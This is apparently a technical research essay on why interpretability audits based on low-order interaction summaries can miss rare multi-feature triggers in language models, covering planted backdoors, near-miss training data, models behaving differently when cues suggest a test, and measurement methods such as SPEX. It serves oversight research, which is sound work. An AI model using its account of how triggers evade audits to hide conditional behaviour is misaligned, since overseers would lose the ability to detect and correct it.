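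An analyst might not see even the small loss. A sample of 10,000 random masks has only about a 1% chance of including a 20-feature trigger. If the sample misses the trigger, the measured R² would be almost exactly 1. The behaviour could still occur in use, because a widely used system receives far more inputs than any test includes. In a billion uniform draws, the trigger would appear about 950 times.

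### Sensitivity, and the comparison with parity

Average sensitivity is a poor warning sign for the same reason. For an AND of k features, it is k · 2¹⁻ᵏ, which Bun (*Influence and Stability*, lecture notes, 2022) describes as exponentially small. For 20 features, the average is about 0.00004, while the maximum sensitivity is 20.

The average is low because the output seldom changes, not because the interactions are low-order. Weighting each set's size by its share of the variance gives the typical order, which is 10 for an AND of 20 features. Estimating total influence by flipping features at random would not reveal the rule either. In 10,000 trials on a prompt with 100 features, the expected number of flips that switch the trigger on or off is 0.004.

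A parity of the same 20 features can't hide in this way. If the log-odds rise by 5 whenever an even number of the features is present, the rise occurs on half of all masks and adds 6.25 to the variance. A pairwise summary can't explain any of that added variance.

| For 20 features and an effect of 5 | AND | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Share of masks with the effect | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 2 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.00004 | 20 |
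| Maximum sensitivity | 20 | 20 |
| R² of the best pairwise summary | 0.99998 | 0.14 |
| Non-constant terms in the AND basis | 1 | 1,048,575 |
| Non-constant terms in the parity basis | 1,048,575 | 1 |

A high R² for a pairwise summary is therefore strong evidence against a large effect from a high-order parity, but almost none against a large effect from a rare conjunction.

### What the average-case theorems guarantee here

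Turturean proved that, for outputs between 0 and 1, some feature has an influence of at least about 0.0025 · Var(f)^(5/2)/d⁶, where influence is the average squared change in the output when the feature flips. This bound gets smaller as the variance falls. In an AND of k features, each feature's influence is exactly 2¹⁻ᵏ.

With 10 features, the guaranteed influence is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ and the true influence is 0.002. With 20 features, the figures are about 4 × 10⁻²⁶ and 0.000002. The theorem holds in both cases, but the influence it guarantees is far too small to detect.

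A sharper theorem would not help much, because the true influence is so small. The inequality behind the proof, in the form Blanc and colleagues give, already comes close to it. A certificate for an AND needs k features on the triggering input and one on any other. With these sizes, the inequality gives a lower bound of about 4/(k · 2ᵏ), which for 20 features is a tenth of the true influence.

The query procedure based on the theorem may not read any features. In Turturean's version, it stops once the remaining variance is at most ε²δ/2, where ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted share of exceptions. If both are 0.1, this threshold is 0.0005. An AND of 11 features has a smaller variance than that from the start, so the procedure predicts a value close to 0 for every input, which amounts to the summary "the assistant replies in English". This satisfies the guarantee because only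 one input in 2,048 is an exception, well below the permitted tenth.

Ruling out this answer for a 20-feature trigger requires setting δ below 2⁻²⁰. The bound on the number of readings contains the factor δ⁻⁸, which would then exceed 10⁴⁸. If the output also has an ordinary part, the influential feature that the theorem guarantees can belong to that part, in which case an analyst who finds it learns nothing about the trigger.

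### How many features the masks keep

An analyst who already has a triggered prompt is in a better position, because all the trigger features are present at the start. Each mask then removes some of the prompt's features. If a mask keeps each feature independently with probability p, it keeps all k trigger features with probability pᵏ, so the choice of p makes a large difference.

| Share of features kept | Masks in 10,000 with a full 10-feature trigger | Masks in 10,000 with a full 20-feature trigger | Part of the 20-feature effect predicted by the best pairwise summary |
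|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.02% |
| 75% | 563 | 32 | 9% |
| 90% | 3,487 | 1,216 | 68% |
| 95% | 5,987 | 3,585 | 92% |

The last column uses Ma and colleagues' formula for interaction weights at any value of p. For an AND, the weight on sets of size j is proportional to the probability that a mask removes exactly j of the trigger features. When masks keep 50% of features, they remove about ten of the 20 trigger features, so most of the weight lies near order 10. When they keep 95%, they remove one on average, and most of the weight moves to low orders. The pairwise summary then predicts 92% of the effect when the trigger is complete and 17% when one feature is missing. The second figure should be zero, but the two cases are now easy to tell apart.

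A pairwise summary's R² can fall when masks keep 95% of the features instead of 50%, even though the summary becomes a far better guide to what the triggered prompt does. Suppose the ordinary part of the log-odds is a sum of single-feature effects. Its variance falls from 1 to 0.19 because those features now vary less. The trigger's variance rises to about 5.7, and the pairwise summary misses some of it, so the summary's R² falls from 0.99998 to 0.89. R² values from different mask distributions are therefore not comparable.

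Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) explain in *The Query Channel* that LIME draws its masks almost uniformly, while KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, uses a distribution from game theory. KernelSHAP gives extra weight to masks that keep nearly all or nearly none of the features. In a 100-feature prompt, about 16% of masks drawn in proportion to these weights would keep all of a given 20-feature trigger.

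The same contrast appears in single-feature scores. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) compares the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value, which is the average effect of adding a feature, with all masks weighted equally. The Shapley value divides the coefficient of a k-feature AND term by k, and the Banzhaf value divides it by 2ᵏ⁻¹. For a 20-feature trigger with an effect of 5, each feature has a Shapley value of 0.25 and a Banzhaf value of about 0.00001.

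The Shapley value is larger because it averages over random orders of adding the features. In every order, the effect appears when the last trigger feature is added, and each of the 20 is equally likely to be last. But equal scores of 0.25 don't show that the features work only together. Summing the scores of 19 trigger features gives an expected effect of 4.75, but the actual effect with only those 19 present is zero.

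Mask density also limits how much an analyst can learn from each query. Karakaya and Ercetin treat masked queries as a communication channel and show that reliable explanation is impossible if it requires more information than the queries can carry. Their theorem covers a general set of candidate explanations and their experiments use linear ones, but a similar calculation applies to an AND. If a query reveals only whether the trigger is active, it carries at most the entropy of that answer. For 20 trigger features, this is 0.00002 bits per query when masks keep half the features and 0.94 bits when they keep 95%. Identifying the 20 features among 100 takes about 69 bits, so masks that keep half the features would require at least 3.4 million queries.

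None of this helps if the prompt lacks even one trigger feature, because no mask of that prompt can then activate the behaviour.

### Short descriptions that a fit will not find

The rule that low-order summaries miss is only a single term in the AND basis, but it is hard to know which term to include. Measuring its coefficient directly is also unreliable, because errors in the outputs accumulate. With 20 features and an independent error of 0.01 in each output, the coefficient's typical error is about 10, twice the size of the effect.

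A low-order summary can even approximate an AND on every input, if it is chosen to limit the largest error instead of the average one. Bun and Thaler (2022) survey this kind of approximation in *Approximate Degree in Classical and Quantum Computing*. The approximate degree of a function is the lowest order at which some polynomial stays within a fixed error of the function, usually one third, on all inputs. For an AND of k features it is only of order √k, whereas for a parity it is proportional to k.

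*An Optimal Separation Between Certificate Complexity and Approximate Degree* (Balodis, 2026) gives a construction based on W, the number of missing features. The AND of k features is 1 when W = 0 and 0 otherwise, so the construction needs a polynomial in W that is large at 0 and small at 1, 2, …, k. Chebyshev polynomials stay between −1 and 1 on an interval and grow very quickly just outside it. Stretching the interval to cover 1 to k leaves 0 just outside, and a degree of order √k then produces a large enough gap. Balodis credits Nisan and Szegedy, and Paturi, with the proof that a lower order is not enough.

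For ten features, pairs are already enough. The polynomial

(W² − 11W + 20)/30

equals 2/3 when no feature is missing and stays between −1/3 and 1/3 for every other value of W. By the same method, order 3 is enough for 20 features and order 7 for 100.

Least-squares fitting will not produce such a polynomial. On uniform masks, this one has a mean squared error of 0.077, about 84 times that of the best pairwise fit, because it is often wrong by about a third on inputs without the trigger. With the effect scaled to 5 and the ordinary part predicted perfectly, its R² would be −0.89, which is worse than always predicting the mean. But on a triggered input it predicts 67% of the effect, while the fit with an R² of 0.977 predicts 5.5%, so an analyst who selects summaries by R² will discard the one that gives some warning.

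### Features that are neither independent nor balanced

The figures so far assume that each feature is present half the time, independently of the others. Features of real text often occur together, which can make a long conjunction common. Suppose half of all texts are formal letters, and each of ten features appears in 90% of letters and 10% of other texts, independently within each group. Each feature is still present in half of all texts, but all ten appear together in about 17% of texts, compared with 0.1% if they were independent. An effect that common would add a lot to the variance, and a summary could predict part of it from a few features that indicate a letter.

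Ma and colleagues' identity between unexplained variance and high-order interactions requires independent features. When features are dependent, R² still measures how well a summary fits, but the variance no longer divides into separate shares for each order of interaction.

Even a short conjunction can be rare, because most words are absent from most texts. Three words that each appear independently in 1% of texts occur together in one text in a million, about as rarely as 20 independent features that are each present half the time. A pairwise summary fitted to such texts predicts only 3% of the conjunction's effect on a text that contains all three words. A summary of order 3 could express the rule, but a sample of 10,000 texts would probably include no text with all three words. Masking a text that contains them is much more informative, since one uniform mask in eight keeps all three.

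A trained model might not need all 20 features. If any 18 were enough, the behaviour would appear on about one uniform mask in 5,000, or roughly twice in a sample of 10,000. With an effect of 5, the best pairwise summary would still have an R² of at least 0.995.

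## Do architecture and training steer networks away from high-order behaviour?

So far, we have assumed that the model has the French-replying rule, but a network might not learn such a rule. Many experiments show that networks tend to learn simple functions, which could make long triggers unlikely. However, a conjunction of 20 features is complex by some measures of simplicity and extremely simple by others.

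The best-known form of this tendency is spectral bias, in which a network learning a function of continuous inputs fits the slowly varying components before the rapidly varying ones. For features that are either present or absent, the components are parities instead of waves, and a parity's order corresponds to a wave's frequency. Average sensitivity is a weighted average of these orders, so Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, treat a bias towards low sensitivity as the counterpart of spectral bias for sequences.

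### What networks compute before training

Part of the bias exists before training starts. In *Neural Networks are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) studied a perceptron, a threshold gate that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its n binary inputs is positive. They proved that if each random weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, the number of input strings that give output 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

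The proof fixes the sizes of the weights first and then the signs. With two features whose weights have sizes 1 and 2, the output is 1 on three of the four inputs if both weights are positive, on two if only the larger is positive, on one if only the smaller is positive, and on none if both are negative. Each choice of signs gives a different count, whatever the number of features.

A random perceptron is equally likely to output 1 on each possible number of inputs. Very few functions output 1 on just one input, while a great many do so on about half of them, so a particular function with an extreme count is much more likely than one with a count near half. With seven features, a random perceptron outputs 1 on exactly one input with probability 1/128, and only seven of its possible functions do this. Each is a conjunction of seven conditions, requiring one particular feature to be present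 and the other six to be absent. On average, each of these functions turns up in about one random perceptron in 900, although there are 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of seven features.

"Low entropy" in the paper's title means that the output is nearly always the same. Fourier entropy is a different quantity. Mingard and colleagues also proved that, for very wide networks, each added layer of ReLU units strengthens the bias. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise.

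Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers and LSTMs with random weights. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. They estimated each network's average sensitivity, mostly on strings of 20 bits, and divided it by the length. A Boolean function chosen at random would score about 1/2. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers clustered near zero far more than LSTMs did. With the smaller starting weights usual in practice, both scored low, though transformers were somewhat lower.

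### How training fills the gaps

To see what training adds, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. About 10¹² such strings exist, so the training set almost certainly contains no two that differ in only one bit. The sensitivity of the learned function therefore reflects the network and its training rather than the data. Both types of network began with low sensitivity and became more sensitive as they fitted the labels. Once they had fitted every label, the transformers were much less sensitive than the LSTMs. On two collections of film reviews, sensitivity also rose during training, but the transformers did not consistently end up less sensitive than the LSTMs.

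A more direct test holds one feature fixed. If feature 2 is present in every training example, x₂ is always +1, so the terms x₂x₃ and x₃ are identical on the training data. In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) tested which of the two a network learns. Their target was a function of 11 bits. The first three bits select a window of up to three other bits, and the output is the majority vote in that window. They froze one bit during training, let it vary during testing, and repeated each experiment 40 times.

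If a bit is frozen during training, a network that learns only the terms without it will ignore that bit. Half the network's mean squared error in the test then equals the bit's influence, which can be calculated in advance. For transformers and ordinary multi-layer networks, half the error was close to this value for every bit tested. The MLP-Mixer architecture also learned some of the higher-order terms, and its error followed the same pattern with an offset.

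In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues extended this to missing combinations of features. Consider the majority vote of three voters,

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2,

and suppose that voters 1 and 2 never both vote no in the training data. The product (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is then always 0, so adding any multiple of it makes no difference to the training error. Adding x₃/2 times this product removes the third-order term and leaves

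(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2.

Of all the functions that fit the data, this one has the least weight on high orders. It is correct on every combination seen in training. But if voters 1 and 2 vote no and voter 3 votes yes, it outputs +1, although the majority is −1. If all three vote no, it outputs −3.

Abbe and colleagues proved that training finds such lowest-degree functions in three simplified kinds of network, and their experiments suggest that transformers without causal masking also tend towards them. Language models use causal masking, which lets each position use information only from earlier ones. This masking can weaken the tendency, as can very large learning rates and functions that depend on many features.

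### How networks learn a parity

Parity is the hardest case for a learner that relies on low-order terms, because parity has none. Different parities are uncorrelated, so if the label is the parity of features 1 to 4, the parity of features 1 to 3 predicts it no better than any other wrong parity. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that, with a constant level of noise, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows at least as fast as n raised to a power proportional to k, where n is the number of features and k is the number that determine the label.

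Networks can learn parities of a few features. Barak and colleagues trained 15 network configurations on parities of two to four features out of up to 30. With a suitable learning rate, each configuration succeeded in at least a fifth of its runs within 100,000 steps. The error typically stayed at chance level for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

One might suspect a random search that eventually gets lucky, but then some runs would finish very early, and none of a million did. The gradient contains a weak signal from the start. For a hidden unit σ(w·x), the average gradient on the weight of feature i is proportional to the average of

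σ′(w·x) · x_S · xᵢ,

where S is the set of relevant features. This is a Fourier coefficient of σ′(w·x). If feature i is in S, the two copies of xᵢ cancel and the coefficient has order k − 1. Otherwise, it has order k + 1. With suitable starting weights the lower-order coefficients are larger, so relevant features receive slightly larger updates, and the difference builds up long before the error shows it.

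The results for longer strings depend on how many bits matter. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 30,000 strings of 40 bits. When the label was the parity of four of the bits, transformers learned the rule, while LSTMs memorised the training data and did no better than chance on new strings. LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, which transformers failed to learn. Sparse parities also become difficult as they grow, and transformers did not generalise well when the label depended on five bits out of 100.

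### Why highly sensitive transformers are fragile

Transformers can represent the parity of a long string, so their failure to learn it needs another explanation. Hahn and Rofin found one in how the loss changes around a solution. Their argument has four steps:

1. An attention head outputs a weighted average over all positions. In a long input, a single position usually contributes about 1/n of it, so flipping one bit hardly changes the average.
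2. A network that must give a different answer after every flip has to magnify these small differences. It can use large weights or layer normalisation, which divides the activations at each position by their spread. If the spread is close to zero, the division magnifies a great deal.
3. For a function with average sensitivity as(f), the average squared magnification, multiplied by a constant that grows with the weights, must be at least about as(f)/√(n log n). For parity, this requirement grows roughly like √n.
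4. A spread close to zero depends on a precise balance among the parameters. Almost any small random change to them destroys the balance, and the sensitivity falls with it.

The result is a lower bound on sharpness, the average squared change in the output after a small random change to the parameters. For outputs of +1 and −1 and very long inputs, sharpness is at least

as(f)/n − L · e^(−Ω(d)),

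where L is the number of layers, d is the width, and Ω(d) grows in proportion to d. The second term is tiny in a wide network. For parity the first term is 1, which is the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. However small the change to the parameters, it ruins the solution on long enough inputs. Training would have to find an extremely narrow minimum and stay in it.

Experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits are consistent with this. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority and two simpler functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In training runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the loss fell. Hahn and Rofin note that their theorem describes the limit of long inputs and covers transformers without causal masking. They also note that it concerns the shape of the loss, so it doesn't directly describe training.

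*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) examines how sensitivity varies from input to input, as well as its average. It proves that, once inputs are long enough, almost every random transformer has many inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, whether it involves all the bits or just a few, so a random transformer almost never computes it on long strings. The same argument rules out the function that copies the first bit, which transformers easily learn at ordinary lengths, so the theorem may start to apply only at lengths far beyond those in use.

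Depth also affects how sensitive a transformer can be to changes in its input. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer has an average sensitivity of at most √n times a power of log n, so it cannot compute the parity of all n bits. Each attention head outputs a ratio of two sums with one term per input bit. The rest of the computation has a fixed size, so the answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of low-degree polynomials. An earlier theorem by Daniel Kane limits how sensitive such signs can be. The bound is nearly tight, because one layer can compute a majority vote, whose average sensitivity is of order √n.

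More layers remove the limit. Kozachinskiy and colleagues construct a four-layer transformer that computes parity with ordinary softmax attention, with or without causal masking, and without layer normalisation. If m of the input bits are 1, the first layers compute a number that depends on m, and a later layer uses it to direct nearly all attention to position m. The positional encoding there records whether m is odd or even, which is the parity. For inputs of length n, the attention score at position m must exceed all others by an amount of order n⁶, and the positional encodings must grow with n. The construction proves that a solution exists but gives no reason to expect training to find it.

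### What weakens the bias

Writing out intermediate steps removes most of the difficulty. To find the parity of a long string, a model can record the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bit, so each step has low sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way and found that sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits. The final answer is still the parity of all the bits, so a model that reasons in writing before it answers can build a very high-order function out of low-order steps.

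Unbalanced inputs also make parities easier to learn. When each feature is present half the time, a parity has no correlation with any single feature. If each feature is instead present independently with probability 0.9, so that xᵢ averages 0.8, the covariance between a parity of k features and any one of them is 0.8ᵏ⁻¹ · 0.36. This is 0.18 when k is 4 and 0.005 when k is 20. The covariance with an irrelevant feature is exactly zero, so a learner could pick out all 20 relevant features one at a time from tens of thousands of examples. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can learn parities efficiently when the input distribution is favourable. Words in real text are far from balanced, so the difficulty of learning parities on uniform bit strings is weak evidence about language.

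A third kind of help comes from the target function itself. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues described the staircase property in 2021, with functions such as

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄.

The first term correlates with a single feature, so the network finds it quickly. Once x₁ affects the hidden units, the second term requires only one new feature, as does each later term. The network therefore reaches the fourth-order term in easy steps, whereas learning x₁x₂x₃x₄ on its own would require finding all four features together. The order of the training examples can have a similar effect. Abbe and colleagues' degree curriculum starts with inputs in which few features are −1 and gradually admits more, which speeds up the learning of high-order terms.

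### Why the bias does not exclude a rare conjunction

Nearly all the evidence against high-order functions concerns parities and other sensitive functions, so these results don't show that a trained model is unlikely to contain a trigger of order 20. By the same measures, an AND of 20 features is about as simple as a non-constant function can be.

| For 20 features and balanced inputs | Parity | AND |
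|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the output | 1 bit | 0.00002 bits |
| Average sensitivity | 20 | 0.00004 |
| Inputs on which no single flip changes the output | None | All but about 1 in 50,000 |
| Lower-order terms that lead up to the highest one | None | All |

Mingard and colleagues found a bias towards outputs that are nearly always the same, such as the output of a rare AND. In Hahn and Rofin's sharpness bound, as(f)/n is practically zero for an AND, so the bound doesn't constrain it. Their requirement for magnification on individual inputs also allows a share of exceptions equal to the number of attention heads divided by n², which is one input in 1,250 with eight heads and 100 positions. The inputs on which a 20-feature AND is sensitive are much rarer, so all of them could be exceptions. Kövér and colleagues' theorem doesn't exclude an AND either, since flipping one feature never changes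 the output on an input that lacks two or more of the features.

An AND is also easy to build. A single ReLU unit can add up 20 features and subtract 19, which gives 1 when all are present and 0 otherwise. One attention layer can do the same by averaging the 20 positions and comparing the result with a threshold just below 1.

It also satisfies the staircase condition, because its Fourier expansion contains every subset of the 20 features. On balanced inputs, the correlation between each feature and the output is only about 0.001. But someone who plants a trigger can choose the training data, and if half of the examples contain the full trigger and the rest are random, the correlation rises to 0.58.

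A few triggered examples are then enough to identify the features. Suppose the trigger consists of 20 features out of 100. Each triggered example contains those 20 and about half of the other 80. After ten triggered examples, the features common to all of them are exactly the right 20 about 92% of the time. Gradient descent doesn't work by intersecting sets, but the calculation shows how much information ten examples carry. For a parity of 20 features out of 100, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets, and a nearly correct set gives no hint of the right one. An AND is therefore easier to learn than a parity when the training data includes triggered examples, but it is harder to notice.

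### Which conditional behaviours could arise unplanted?

If nobody plants a trigger, examples of it must come from the ordinary training data. Suppose the 20 features never occur together in training and the assistant always replies in English. The simplest function that fits is then the constant "English", and a network biased towards low-degree functions will not add a trigger to it. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) similarly proves that the lowest-degree function that fits the training data ignores any single feature that never varied in that data.

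Training can still produce a behaviour that depends on several features occurring together, even if it teaches the effect of each feature separately. Suppose the log-odds of a French reply start at −6, and each of five features adds 1.5. In training, the features appear only one at a time, and the assistant replies in French about 1% of the time. If all five appear together after release, the log-odds reach 1.5 and the probability is 82%. With four features it is 50%, and with three it is 18%. Nobody planted this behaviour, and no training example showed it. It comes from a sum of single-feature effects, which is the kind of function a low-degree bias encourages. A first-order summary of the log-odds would describe it exactly, provided the analyst's prompts include the features.

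Learning a strict conjunction requires more specific data, because the examples must show that each feature is necessary. Let W again be the number of trigger features missing from a prompt, and suppose the trigger has ten features. The table shows how the lowest-degree rule that fits the AND depends on which values of W occur in training.

| Values of W in training | Lowest-degree rule | Order | Output with five features missing |
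|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 1 − W/10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 and 10 | (1 − W)(1 − W/10) | 2 | −2 |
| 0 to 10 | AND of all ten features | 10 | 0 |

If the ten features always appear together or not at all, the rule responds in proportion to how many are present, and a first-order summary would reveal it. With near misses (prompts missing exactly one feature), as in the second row, the rule outputs a score of 1 for the full trigger and zero or less for everything else. If the assistant replies in French whenever the score exceeds one half, its replies follow the exact ten-feature AND, even though the score is only of order 2. A summary of the score could then reveal a rule that a summary of the replies would miss. Someone planting a trigger can write near misses on purpose, but ordinary data would have to contain them by chance or for some other reason.

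Errors in the data make networks less likely to learn long conjunctions. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on bit strings in which they had randomly flipped some bits after computing the labels. For 3,200 random functions of five to eight relevant bits, the transformers usually learned a less sensitive function than the true one. Their accuracy on equally noisy test data was close to the best possible, so it did not reveal that they had missed the true rule. In one controlled case, the simpler rule and the true rule were almost equally accurate on noisy data, and transformers learned the true one only when an extra term in the training objective rewarded sensitivity.

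If the trigger is an AND of 20 features and noise flips each feature with probability 5%, a balanced prompt that appears to contain all 20 contained them before the noise with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A yes-or-no predictor that minimises errors would therefore never answer "French". With ten features the probability is 60%, so the predictor would answer "French" when all ten appear. A language model outputs probabilities and could still learn the 36%, but training would push it only weakly to learn anything so rare. Peters and colleagues caution that natural datasets may not be noisy enough for this effect to be strong.

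Memorised text is a plausible natural source of long conjunctions. A passage that occurs many times in the training data pairs a long run of words with one continuation, while other texts share some of those words but continue differently. Predicting both correctly may require the model to use many words at once. A few distinctive words may be enough, though, so the number that matter has to be measured.

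For a model to learn to behave differently under test, its training must include both prompts that look like tests and prompts that don't, and it must do better in training by treating them differently. If every training prompt looked like a test, the low-degree bias would favour a rule that ignores the difference. If the difference did matter in training, the model would probably have many cues, such as artificial names, unusual formatting or an implausible scenario. A rule that adds up these cues and compares the total with a threshold would still work when a few are absent. It would therefore be active on far more prompts than a strict AND of the same cues, and low-order effects would account for more of its behaviour.

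## What have interaction measurements on language models found?

Training doesn't rule out long conjunctions, so we need to measure which interactions trained models use. Most of the direct measurements come from two groups. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University writes a model's output as a sum of AND terms, usually for about ten features at a time. A group at the University of California, Berkeley uses parities and can handle inputs with about 1,000 features. Both groups report that a short list of interactions, mostly of low order, reproduces much of a model's output on masked inputs.

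### Why AND terms always match the output

Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) proved in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* that a complete sum of AND terms matches a network's output on every mask. Such a sum can match any table that lists one number per mask. The constant term is the value when every feature is removed. Each single feature then gets the coefficient that makes the sum correct when only that feature is present. Each pair gets the coefficient that corrects the remaining error when only those two features are present, and so on up to the full set.

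Each mask adds one new coefficient, which can be set to cancel any remaining error. The match would be exact even if the outputs were random numbers, so we can't learn anything about the network from it.

Most of the measured interaction coefficients are close to zero. Ren and colleagues found that 10 to 100 AND terms were enough to approximate the output of most of the networks they tested. One of their examples of an AND term is the phrase "take it easy", whose three words together mean "calm down".

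### The conditions for a short list

The group's later sparsity theorem, by Ren and colleagues, gives three conditions under which only a few AND terms matter:

1. No interaction above some order M has any effect.
2. The average output rises as masks keep more features.
3. The average output doesn't fall too steeply as masks remove features. If masks keep m′ features instead of m, the average must remain at least (m′/m)ᵖ times as high, for some constant p.

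The number of terms above a given strength then grows roughly as a power of n rather than as 2ⁿ, unless positive and negative terms of the same order almost cancel.

Since the theorem assumes the first condition, it can't be evidence that high-order interactions are absent.

Ren and colleagues tested the theorem on three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 sentences and ten words from each. Between 85% and 90% of the sentences met the second condition, and p was usually between 0.9 and 1.5. On average, 30 to 50 of the 1,024 possible interactions had at least 5% of the strength of the strongest one, compared with the theorem's upper bound of about 180 to 290. Because M was 9, the first condition excluded only the interaction among all ten words.

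In the same experiments, the measured high-order interactions were usually close to zero, which is direct evidence about order. But this method can underestimate the order. Suppose a model uses an AND of 15 words, and the analyst varies ten words, only three of which are in the AND. If the other 12 words in the AND stay in the text, the rule looks like an AND of three words.

A prompt that contains a trigger would probably fail the third condition. Suppose that a prompt has 100 features, 20 of which form a trigger, and that half of the model's score on the full prompt comes from the trigger and half from a sum of single-feature effects. Removing one random feature lowers the single-feature half by 1% on average and disables the trigger 20% of the time. The average score falls to 89.5% of its original value, which requires p to be at least 11. We can therefore infer little about triggered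 prompts from the values of 0.9 to 1.5 on ordinary sentences.

The number of terms also depends on how analysts choose to describe the network's output. An OR of m features, such as "at least one patch of the image is blue sky", expands into 2ᵐ − 1 AND terms. To avoid this, the group's newer method also allows OR terms. It splits the output on each mask into an AND part and an OR part, and chooses the split that minimizes the sum of the absolute coefficients, which favours a short list.

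### How interactions change during training

In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tracked the order of interactions while networks learned to classify images, text and three-dimensional shapes. Before training, most of the interaction strength was at medium orders. Independent random outputs would give a similar pattern. With ten features, the total strength of the AND terms would peak at order six, because there are many sets of six features and random variation accumulates in the terms for larger sets.

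Training then had two phases. First, medium- and high-order interactions shrank towards zero while low-order ones grew. Later, the networks learned interactions of increasing order, starting at about the time the gap between training and test loss began to widen, which is a sign of overfitting.

These results suggest that networks can learn high-order interactions if trained for long enough. The group interprets these interactions as overfitted patterns that generalise poorly. But an overfitted interaction still changes the output on any input that activates it, so an overseer would want to know about it.

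Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, found a similar sequence in supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on example answers. They fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with up to eight billion parameters, on emotion labels, legal questions or general instructions. Within about the first 1,000 steps, the models lost many interactions, most of them high-order. The remaining interactions were mostly low-order, and usually more than half of their total strength came from interactions that also appeared in a different model. With further fine-tuning, many new high-order interactions emerged.

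The researchers classify most of the lost interactions and the late new ones as noise because they are high-order, are absent from a comparison model, and have positive and negative effects that largely cancel. A planted trigger would meet the first two criteria, because it would involve many features and occur in only one model.

The cancellation test could also miss a trigger, because it divides the net effect of a group of interactions by their total strength. Suppose 100 noise terms each have an effect of +0.5, another 100 each have an effect of −0.5, and a single trigger term has an effect of 5. The net effect is 5 and the total strength is 105, so the ratio is under 5%. The group would look like noise even though it contains a term ten times as strong as any other.

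An interaction that matters in one model can also be absent from another. On the altered trolley problem, Kang and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's errors involved the words "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Llama 3.2 3B did about as badly, with an accuracy of 11.8%. But its strongest interactions included one among the words "you haven't yet" in the story's last sentence. Deleting that sentence raised its accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence gives another reason for the correct answer.

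### The representation bottleneck

An earlier result from Zhang's group seems to contradict the claim that networks use mostly low-order interactions. In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021) reported that networks learn very simple and very complex interactions but few in between. "Order" has a different meaning in this work, however. The researchers measured the interaction between two features i and j while m other features were present, and they called m the order. For each m they averaged

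v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

over all contexts S of m features. They then averaged the absolute value of the result over pairs and inputs.

In image classifiers and networks for tabular data, the interactions were strong when the context contained less than about 10% or more than about 90% of the features, and weak when it contained about half. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found the same U-shaped pattern in other architectures, including text transformers on three datasets.

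They explain why interactions are weak in mid-sized contexts by the number of possible contexts. With 100 features, a pair has 98 contexts of size 1 and 98 of size 97, but about 2.5 × 10²⁸ of size 49. The training signal for a pair varies greatly across mid-sized contexts, which makes the interaction harder to learn.

An AND of only the two features contributes equally to this curve at every context size. An AND of 20 features in a 100-feature input contributes to each of its pairs only when the context contains the other 18. On average, it has its full effect when all 98 other features are present, 12% of it when 88 are, and less than 1/260,000 of it when 49 are. A long AND would therefore raise the right-hand end of the curve and leave the middle almost unchanged.

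A parity of 20 features would produce the whole U-shaped curve. Its pairwise effect is large when the context is empty or full. At intermediate context sizes, the effect is positive in about half of the contexts and negative in the rest, so its average is close to zero. We therefore can't tell from the curve how many features interact. Strong effects in nearly complete contexts are consistent with long conjunctions but don't prove that any exist.

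### How SPEX searches long inputs

Measuring every AND coefficient takes 1,024 queries for 10 features and about a million for 20. SPEX, the Berkeley group's method, avoids this growth by assuming that only a few Fourier coefficients are large. Kang and colleagues choose masks that add many coefficients together in a controlled way, then work out which coefficient dominates each sum.

**Collisions.** SPEX first draws several random groups of features. Starting from one mask, it flips every combination of these groups, so a feature in two flipped groups returns to its original state. For example, with three features and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the four combinations change no features, features 1 and 2, features 2 and 3, or features 1 and 3. On these four masks, x₁x₂ and x₃ have the same value, so the queries can determine only the sum of their coefficients.

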